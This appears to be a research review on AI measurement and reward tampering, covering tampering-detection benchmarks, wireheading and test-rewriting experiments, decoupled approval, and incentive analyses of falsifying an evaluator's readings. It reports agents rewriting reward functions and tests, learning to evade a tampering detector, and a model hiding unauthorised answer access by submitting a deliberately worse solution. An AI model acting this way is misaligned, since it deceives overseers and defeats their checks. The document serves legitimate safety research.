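The robber runs the same command in both programs. If the protector in the program on the right had forgotten to alter the description, the description would have listed a rock, and the three measurements would have disagreed.

The other datasets are less tidy. For *generated stories*, GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to earn a set profit by a deadline, then judged what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reading the transaction records. GPT-4 also judged whether the AI would really make the money, so the "truth" labels are GPT-4's opinions. *Text properties*, which the team itself calls very artificial, gives rules for rewriting a passage, and the task is to determine whether the last rule's condition holds. The measurements check the rewritten text for features that rule would add, such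 as a reference to a film, but other rules can add similar features. In *function correctness*, the measurements are test results for a program. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

| Dataset | Training examples | Share that are fake positives | Model used | Score for predicting that all measurements are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
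| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 13% | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 2% | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 4.5% | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.80 |

The scores in the last column and the detection scores are both areas under the ROC curve (AUROC). A detection score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A score well below 0.5 means that the method has found a relevant difference but tends to rank fake positives above real ones. Roger and colleagues compare only positives because an agent has no incentive to make a success look like a failure.

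### How the detection methods work

The simplest method trains a model only on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements will be good. In trusted data this is the same as predicting success, so the model will ideally learn about the diamond rather than the readings. Another baseline trains the model to predict the measurements on all the data and relies on the model being less confident about fake positives.

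The probing methods take the model trained to predict measurements on all the data, leave it unchanged, and train a probe to read its internal activity. One version just trains the probe on the trusted set. The others use more of the structure of the problem.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples, which contain no tampering, from untrusted examples with conflicting measurements, which probably contain some. The probe then classifies examples whose measurements are all good. This should work if the model represents successful tampering similarly to tampering that partly failed.

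*Dirtiness probing* looks for unusual inputs using a probe trained to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. Both real and fake positives in the untrusted set are harder than anything in the trusted set, but the fake ones may be even more unusual. If so, the probe will give them a higher probability of being untrusted than it gives the real ones.

*Probing after concept erasure*, or PACE, deletes what the model knows about the readings and looks at what remains. It takes the average activity for untrusted examples with all-good measurements, subtracts the average for the other untrusted examples, and calls the difference *d*. Each activity vector *z* then loses its component in that direction:

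$$z \;\longrightarrow\; z-\langle z,n\rangle\,n, \qquad n=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

A probe trained on the trusted set now has to use something else to recognise success. Suppose the activity has two coordinates, one for good readings and one for the diamond's presence. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0) and an ordinary failure is (0, 0). If 80% of the untrusted positives are real, as in the diamond data, *d* is (1, 0.8). After the deletion, and up to a constant scale, a real positive sits at 0.2, a failure at 0 and a fake positive at −0.8. A probe that ranks successes above failures will therefore rank fake positives below both. But the deletion also removes most of the information about the diamond, because the diamond is usually present when the readings are good. If the data contained hardly any fakes, almost none of that information would be left.

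*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model itself. The model still learns individual measurements from all the data, but it learns the overall verdict only from trusted examples and from untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement. It is therefore never trained to label a fake positive as good. If the model computes the diamond's presence separately from any signs of tampering, the verdict may come to depend only on whether the diamond is present.

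### What the benchmark found

On the diamond data, four methods beat the baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A score of 0.93 means the method ranks a fake above a real diamond in 7 pairs out of 100. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods come to the ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on the true answers. Its account of the individual results puts every method well below the ceiling, but its summary table and discussion describe the best ones as close to it.

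To use a ranking, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off without true answers. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of fake positives. It let through 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. Both probes also worked well as the proportion of fakes varied, though PACE did better when fakes were common relative to real positives, as the two-coordinate example would suggest.

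The results barely changed when the team replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, which suggests that the models succeeded mostly by finding patterns in the data, not by understanding the programs. Exclusion fine-tuning also probably does not work for the reason its designers had in mind, because training the overall verdict without the untrusted positives, and skipping the rest of the procedure, scored 0.90.

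The other datasets were harder:

- In the generated stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, followed by dirtiness probing and PACE. A probe trained on true answers was nearly perfect, and no method came close to it. Probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so what they had learned about success in simple stories pointed the wrong way in complicated ones.
- In text properties, the evidence and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but stayed well short of the ceiling.
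- In function correctness, nothing beat the simplest baselines. The model was poor at predicting both the measurements and the truth, so it may not have had much knowledge to read.

Roger and colleagues point out that a mix of good and bad readings means something different in the last two datasets. A program that is wrong without any tampering often passes some tests and fails others, whereas readings in the diamond programs and the stories rarely conflict unless somebody has interfered. It is therefore unclear whether the failures are due to the methods or the datasets.

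### Detecting tampering or detecting visible evidence of it

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up by the same team, argues that tampering should be easier to detect than most things a supervisor fails to notice. Failed tampering attempts can leave evidence, whereas honest failures just produce bad readings. Also, when the diamond is there, as in the trusted set, its presence makes the readings agree, whereas tampering has to make them agree some other way. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* draws the same distinction, between a model that predicts the diamond will remain and one that predicts it will only appear to. A detector could then flag any forecast of good readings that the model reached in an unusual way. The follow-up concedes that nobody has yet defined measurement tampering precisely enough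 to say whether a given dataset has these properties.

The best method also has a specific weakness. The evidence probe failed on a variant of the stories in which the text stated outright whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor *would find* evidence, which a successful deception prevents. Some versions that trained a whole new model on the same labels, instead of a probe on the existing one, scored between 0.90 and 0.95. Roger and colleagues think that learning to predict the measurements had made the model attend to what the auditor would notice. This is a version of the human simulator, even though the method was designed to avoid relying on the evaluator's view.

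A detector that penalises signs of attempted tampering could also punish an agent for defending against someone else's attempt. If a thief tries to falsify the cameras and the agent stops him, those signs would be present even though the readings were correct.

The experiments also used fixed datasets, in which no agent was trying to get past the detector. An agent rewarded for good readings would learn to avoid partial failures, leaving fewer of the conflicting readings that the best probe trains on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately produce examples of partial tampering, which is easier than fooling every instrument. In the discussion below the follow-up, one reader objected that penalising detected tampering also trains the agent to avoid detection, and that a capable enough agent would eventually do that instead of behaving well. A defender replied that, inside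 the model, tampering might differ so clearly from honest work that a fixed detector would keep working, but the benchmark results provide no evidence for either view.

### Later tests

Since 2023, researchers have tried a wider range of methods and found similar limits. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained many detectors to notice when a model's internal activity differed from its activity in training. They tested them on "quirky" models, which behave abnormally when the input contains a particular trigger. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think the approach may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but not yet where they are serious.

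A detector can also score well on such a test for a trivial reason. In the original version, the trigger was the name "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt, and EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, noted that a detector could reach perfect accuracy just by spotting the name. It made a harder version with many "Alice-like" and "Bob-like" names, in which the Alice-like names in the trusted data did not appear in the detector's test data.

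Other researchers have tried to extract a model's knowledge without using any labels known to be correct, an approach called *unsupervised elicitation*. One method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a case where this has to fail. The researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun and asked a model which poems were better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing connects the sun with the model's own concept of a good poem. An evaluator who asks about a diamond has the same problem if the model represents something else more prominently.

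Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training, which trains a reporter on simple questions. They made the tests harder in three ways, and no method was reliable on any of them.

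One difficulty was that some features were more prominent to the model than the truth. When the text of a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the proposed solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In a set of political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the question was about the facts. For tampering, the competing feature would be what the evaluator will believe. According to the follow-up to the benchmark, this feature would probably be very prominent in models trained on human writing or on predicting measurements that were often falsified.

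Lopsided training data was another difficulty, which an evaluator should expect if most of an agent's work is honest. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. This was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, instead of on the lopsided data. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

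The remaining test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no true answer. The methods produced about the same level of confidence for the opinions as for the maths. A detector with this fault would give a confident answer about what is in a vault even if the model had never worked it out.

Canavan and colleagues also combined easy-to-hard training with unsupervised methods, and averaged many probes. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither solved any of the three problems. The team did not test models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their internal activity.

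A model's internal activity can reveal tampering, and in the diamond programs it did most of the time. Nobody has shown how to tell in advance whether a given detector will work on a given model and task. Researchers can score a detector against true answers they have held back, but an evaluator who needs a detector doesn't have those answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a detector could therefore fail without anyone noticing until the failure was catastrophic.

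## What have experiments found for each kind of tampering?

The incentive results describe agents that choose the best policy for a known objective, which trained systems may not do. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a system with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. If so, a proof that tampering is optimal may be little help in predicting what trained systems do. Experiments can show whether learning algorithms produce tampering, and some recent ones test whether models act on their beliefs about what earns reward.

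### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without the reward. In one example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about trash and cans, not the button. The AI may later learn what the button does, and could then predict that pressing it would train the AI to press the button more and tidy up less. If training has made the AI value tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

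Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, training favours an interest in red objects as much as an interest in reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner objects that their conditions fail in practice, because an AI that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

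Turner states some of the argument's limits. AIXI, the ideal agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, would maximise reward. An agent that happens to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again. A note from 2023 restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Turner also had not analysed systems that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. These systems have already read about rewards, graders and tests, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning they already do about them. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments on the question.

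An agent that tampers by chance, and then tampers more because doing so was rewarded, shows that an agent can learn to tamper without first wanting reward, though this does not refute Turner's argument.

### When a model writes its own reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three conditions. In two of them, the model answered a question and then graded its answer from 0 to 1. In the first, that grade was the reward, so the model controlled its reward directly. In the second, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The third was a control that used the external measure and no self-grades. The first condition involved reward function tampering, because the corrupted channel was the output of the reward function.

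The effect was largest when the models summarised news articles in one sentence. With self-grades as the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Average grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-grades that set the reward exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while still answering 75% of the problems correctly, so a model can tamper and still do its task.

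To inflate its reward, a model only had to learn to write a high number, which training rewarded directly. It is harder to show that a model will tamper in a way that training never rewarded. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new setting, although they had never been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of attempts. Neither retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

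In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 studies, including Denison and colleagues' experiment. They considered whether each study measured the right thing, covered its full range and would generalise to real use. They advised caution about Denison and colleagues' experiment on all three counts and judged it "weakly plausible" evidence. This label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. Their main doubt is whether models would do the same without such an artificial series of training tasks.

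The low rate fits Turner's view, because the models nearly always left the reward function alone when they could have raised their reward by changing it. The rate is less reassuring for a system in heavy use, because a model that tampers at one opportunity in a thousand would tamper about a thousand times in a million opportunities.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In most simulations, rewards reach the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a three-dimensional simulated world without such a channel. The simulator stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the learning algorithm reads that distance. The agent can corrupt the next reading by pushing one block, or all later readings by pushing the other. This is reward function tampering, because it changes the function's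 output. Kumar and colleagues point out that rewriting the function would be no different if it led to the same readings.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several kinds of agent on a task with apples as rewards. The agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if a reading ever differed from the stored value by more than 10. The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried around. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent that learned from rewards it could not affect earned 14.8. This agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so a rate of about 6% does not indicate an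 incentive to tamper.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect tampering and penalised the standard agent whenever the network flagged it. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the penalised agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. Critics of penalties for measurement tampering had feared that training against a detector would teach an agent to evade it, and this happened in this simple setting.

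### How decoupled approval works

Uesato and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. In the first part, *approval*, a supervisor scores each action by its likely long-term consequences and the agent maximises only its next score, much as in MONA. The agent therefore has no reason to walk to the blocks to tamper later. But Uesato and colleagues found that an agent that came across the blocks on its way to an apple would still pick them up, because that raised its next score.

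The second part is *decoupling*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, *a*, and asks the supervisor to score the other, *k*. The score then makes *k* more or less likely in future. If *a* moves the blocks, the false score still goes to *k*, whatever action that is, so tampering gets no more credit than any other action.

Suppose that tampering adds the same amount *c* to the score whatever the agent asked about. Write δ(*s*, *k*) for the supervisor's true score of action *k* in state *s*. The average policy-gradient update is then

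$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once. The corruption therefore cancels out on average. The last term splits into two factors only because the agent draws *a* and *k* independently. In ordinary training they are the same action, so the corruption does not cancel.

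A small example shows how the method works and how it can fail. Suppose the supervisor scores working as 1 and tampering as 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives at that step. Let *p* be the probability that the agent tampers.

| Training method | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without decoupling | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises every score | 1 + 10*p* | 10*p* |
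| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises only its own score | 1 | 10*p* |

In the second case, working stays ahead of tampering by 1, however often the agent tampers. The third case breaks the assumption behind the proof. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback specifically for questions about that action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. With these numbers, training favours tampering once *p* is above 0.1, so an agent that rarely tampers will learn to tamper even less, but one that already tampers often will learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it. If the corruption always replaces the feedback with the same constant, no method can learn from that feedback.

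| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval feedback, which stopped the agents from seeking out the blocks. Decoupling then reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to the accidental rate. The Q-learning agent needs a correction because it updates its estimates more often for actions it queries more often. Without the correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes with the same supervisor feedback. A designer therefore can't predict from the feedback alone what training will favour.

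Turner's objection does not affect this analysis, because Uesato and colleagues calculate which actions the updates make more likely and never assume that the agent wants reward.

The method relies on accurate approval. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the consequences of actions that the agent asked about but did not perform. The supervisor didn't penalise tampering, so it didn't need to recognise it. This is an advantage when tampering is hard to spot, but it leaves the agent with no incentive to avoid disturbing the blocks.

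### Agents that falsify their own observations

There are few experiments in which an agent falsifies only its own observations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for more realistic versions of the delusion box, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could alter the light around it. The clearest test so far is a much simpler task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which an agent has to water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants.

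Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these tasks into text and gave them to four language models without further training. In the tomato task, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3, but only 3.4 by the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. GPT-4.1-mini's observed reward was 10.7 and its hidden score was 3.6. For one version of Qwen3-235B, both figures were 5.0. The gaps show that some models' observations became false, but not that the models were trying to falsify them. The prompts did not explain the task, so a model could have used the bucket by chance. In addition, no model came close to the highest possible observed reward, which was about 55.

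Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on other tasks that offered no way to tamper. On a racetrack, for example, these models learned to game a badly written reward function by stepping back and forth over one tile for points instead of completing laps.

Metoyer classes the experiment with resettable needs as tampering with the input to the reward function. It is a borderline case of observation tampering, because the agent changes the function's input variables without creating a false picture of the world. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent earns reward whenever the sum of the squared needs falls, and a tampering action sets all three needs to zero.

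This reward has a limit, because the gains and losses over an episode of T steps mostly cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(D_t-D_{t+1}\big)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

An agent can earn at most 0.75 by resetting its needs, however often it does so. It can earn up to 1 more by solving its task, which is to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found a route on each that earned at least 1.46 in total while tampering once or twice. An optimal agent would therefore tamper a little and still solve the task.

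The trained agents did not behave like this. With the tampering action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it. In the first task, the agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and their choices stayed close to random. Metoyer concludes that the algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to prefer tampering. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action led to success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 led to success in only 3. An analysis of the optimal policy would have predicted harmless tampering rather than a failure to learn the task.

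### Tampering with tests and misleading judges

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters the ability to rewrite the tests that scored their programs. The prompts never suggested changing the tests. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests. The test results measured whether a program worked and also determined the reward, so rewriting the tests was both measurement tampering and reward function tampering.

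Both models went through the same three stages in each of five training runs. In the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, so that any program would pass. Wu and Tang describe the first stage as failed hacking, but the models may instead have been writing ordinary tests and learned only later that empty ones earned more reward.

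Whether and how soon the models returned to tampering depended on how much reward they could earn without it. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding solutions and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. The optimal agent in the invented example would tamper even for a small advantage, but Phi-4-mini did not.

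Wu and Tang also looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal activity. A pattern associated with taking shortcuts distinguished tampering from other attempts much better than patterns for deception or awareness of being tested. Reducing the training signal from attempts that showed the shortcut pattern suppressed tampering more reliably than removing the pattern while the model wrote its answers. As with the detector in REALab, longer training might teach a model to tamper without showing the pattern. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying a model access to its tests would usually be simpler in practice.

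Training on human feedback can also mislead human judges when no instrument is faulty. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's answers within a few minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems. This resembles deceptive inflation more than measurement tampering, because the model changed only the answers that people were judging.

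In a later case, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then hid this by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks" (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

### Do models act on what they believe the grader wants?

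Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment that comes closer to testing Turner's claim. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

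They tested checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

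The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, though its strength varied, across 14 coding evaluations that tested trivial preferences such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers, while its choices between other authorities changed little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

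Interest in scoring has also appeared when no invented documents were used. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to satisfy that grader.

The o3 results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care more about what earns reward, but they do not show that it values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that seeks approval for another reason, such as to avoid being modified. The models also did not corrupt any channel in these tests, since they only did what they believed the grader wanted. A model with this disposition would have a reason to tamper if it found a way to change the grader's verdict, but the experiment did not provide a way to do so.

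## Which incentive results still hold when the measurements belong to the evaluator?

Højmark and colleagues found that a model adapted its behaviour to what it believed the grader wanted. A grader often judges with its own instruments, which the agent may not otherwise need. Most of the incentive results instead concern an agent that corrupts its own reward function or the observations it also uses to plan.

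Suppose instead that an evaluator takes readings M and forms a judgement J from them, while the agent observes the world through separate sensors. A result carries over if its proof still works once M and J replace the agent's own channel. Lang et al. and Emmons et al. model the human's view explicitly, so their theorems already cover evaluators who meet their premises. The other papers contain no theorem about this case, so the verdicts below on their results are inferences from their premises.

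### The path criterion

The path theorem of Everitt, Carey and colleagues holds unchanged when the measurements belong to the evaluator. Its proof depends only on which variables can affect which and on what the agent maximises, so it doesn't matter who reads the variable in the middle. If the judgement is the reward, the path D → M → J → R allows an incentive to control the readings. The agent has no such incentive if no path leads from the readings to anything it maximises, however poorly people guard the instruments.

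The evaluator's judgement is rarely isolated from the robot's rewards. Even if the judgement never sets a reward, the evaluator may use it to decide whether the robot stays in service, and a robot out of service receives no reward. A path then runs from the readings through the judgement to the robot's later rewards.

The theorem covers a single decision, but the evaluator also makes decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that fixing a policy for each later decision reduces several decisions to one. Fixing the evaluator's policy in this way turns J into a chance node. If the resulting graph has no path, there is no incentive under any rule the evaluator might adopt, provided the rule adds no arrows to the graph.

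A related rule does not carry over to the evaluator's measurements. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that if an observation affects utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The evaluator's readings affect utility through the evaluator's actions. A false belief makes the agent's own choices worse, but it may lead the evaluator to make exactly the choice that the agent's reward favours. The agent therefore has a reason to make its own observations more informative, but not the evaluator's readings.

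The corresponding criterion for intention still holds too, but Ward and colleagues apply it to the agent's model of the world. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, an agent that doesn't know a camera feeds an evaluator cannot intend to mislead anyone by covering it. Training may still reinforce covering the camera if it brings reward.

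Results that rest on the path criterion also still hold, including the proof by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. If the overseer judges from instrument readings, such an agent has no incentive to loosen a sensor today to get a better reading tomorrow, unless the overseer approves of loosening it. The agent can still have an incentive to falsify what the overseer sees today.

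### When tampering no longer blinds the agent

An agent that spoils its own camera loses information, which gives it a reason to leave the camera alone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the reward function uses observations separate from the agent's.

On the first day, a robot can try to deliver a parcel, which succeeds with probability 0.7, or cover a camera with a picture of a delivered parcel, which stays there for both days. That day's reward depends on what the camera shows. On the second day, the robot has to take a parcel to one of two doors, and a sign in view of the camera shows which one. The second day's reward is based on direct confirmation from the customer at the right door rather than on what the camera shows. The robot always succeeds if it can see the sign and otherwise has to guess.

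| Plan | First day | Second day | Total observed reward | Total intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Cover a camera that robot and evaluator share | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cover the evaluator's camera only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The robot does best to work when it shares a camera with the evaluator, and to cover the evaluator's camera when they have separate ones. In general, if work succeeds with probability *p* and losing the view lowers later reward by *v*, covering a shared camera is better than working only when 1 − *p* exceeds *v*. Covering the evaluator's camera alone is better whenever *p* is below 1. Even with a shared camera, a robot in this example would tamper if it succeeded less than half the time.

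The agent regains some incentive not to tamper if it needs the evaluator's information. Suppose the robot cannot see the sign, and the evaluator watches the other camera and tells it which door to use. Covering that camera then yields 1.5 again, so the robot prefers to work. Needing the evaluator no longer deters the robot from covering the camera if it can remove the picture overnight.

The total of 2 also assumes that the first day's verdict is final. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses rewarding an AI system retroactively, once developers have better ways to measure what it did. If a later check cancels the first day's reward with probability *q*, covering the evaluator's camera is worth 2 − *q*, so the robot prefers to work once *q* is above 0.3. The check only changes the choice of an agent that expects it and cares about reward that arrives late.

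### A delusion box around the evaluator

Ring and Orseau placed their delusion box between the world and the agent. If the box surrounds the evaluator instead, their four agents behave differently from one another.

The argument about the reward-seeking agent carries over if the evaluator's judgement is the reward. It only compares amounts of reward, so it works equally well for a device that fakes the evaluator's readings, as long as the evaluator always believes them. An evaluator who sometimes detects the fake raises the confidence that the agent needs. Let *q* be the probability of detection at each step, and suppose that a detected fake earns nothing. With r̄ as the average reward for honest work, the agent prefers the device once its confidence P that the device exists satisfies

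$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r-q}$$

For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold rises from 67% with no detection to 77% if the evaluator detects one fake in five. If the evaluator detects at least half of the fakes, the agent gains nothing even when it is certain that the device exists.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents compute utility from their own observations, so false readings in the evaluator's measurements don't directly raise their utility. That changes if the goal is a message from the evaluator, such as "delivery approved".

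A delusion box around the evaluator would not cut off the knowledge-seeking agent from new information, so the agent has no reason to keep anyone else informed. It may even have a reason to mislead the evaluator. If the evaluator would stop a dangerous experiment, the agent can learn more by falsifying the safety readings so that the experiment continues.

### Scoring by the present reward function

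Current-reward-function optimisation helps only if the evaluator's judgement is used solely to update a later reward function. The agent scores its plans with its current function, so it gains nothing by persuading the evaluator to install an easier one. In that case, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to falsify the readings.

A TI-considering agent may still falsify the evaluator's measurements to *prevent* an update to its reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent walks around the user to avoid a correction. If the user instead looked at a screen and corrected the agent remotely, the agent could stay where it was and make the screen show diamonds. The agent foresees that the readings affect the user's judgement, which affects the later reward function and therefore the agent's own later actions.

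Neither design helps if the reward is the evaluator's judgement. The present reward function and the later ones all give 1 for a favourable verdict, so replacing the later ones with the present one changes nothing. The agent falsifies the readings for the same reason that it taped fake diamonds over its lens in the second grid.

The privacy assumption is a more serious problem. The evaluator's beliefs can't be private to the agent, because people act on their beliefs, for example by sending repair crews, assigning equipment or switching machines off.

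Suppose a robot's reward function counts the parcels it really delivers, and nobody changes this function or its input. The robot has lost a parcel. Its managers give two vans to a robot with a clean record and one van to any other, and each van delivers 10 parcels a day. The robot will therefore deliver 10 parcels a day if it records the loss and 20 if it falsifies the record. Falsifying the record earns more reward, even though the managers' belief has no direct effect on the reward. The extra parcels are real, but the managers might have given the second van to a more reliable robot.

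Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings and recommend checking them case by case. An evaluator would have to list everything people might do differently because of a measurement, which is much harder than checking whether anyone else can see a reward function's code.

### Learning from someone the agent can mislead

The result for uninfluenceable learning partly holds. A direct-learning agent values what the user really wants, so it values a favourable judgement only as evidence. If the agent's likelihood accounts for what the evaluator saw, the agent knows that praise for a faked delivery is weak evidence of how much the user values real ones.

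If the likelihood assumes that the evaluator saw everything, the agent still has no incentive to fake readings to win praise, because under its model fake readings don't affect the feedback. But it will misinterpret the feedback whenever the evaluator misses something. If the evaluator approves a run in which the robot dropped a parcel out of view, the agent will conclude that the user doesn't mind dropped parcels. Even with a correct likelihood, several reward functions can fit all the feedback, an ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe.

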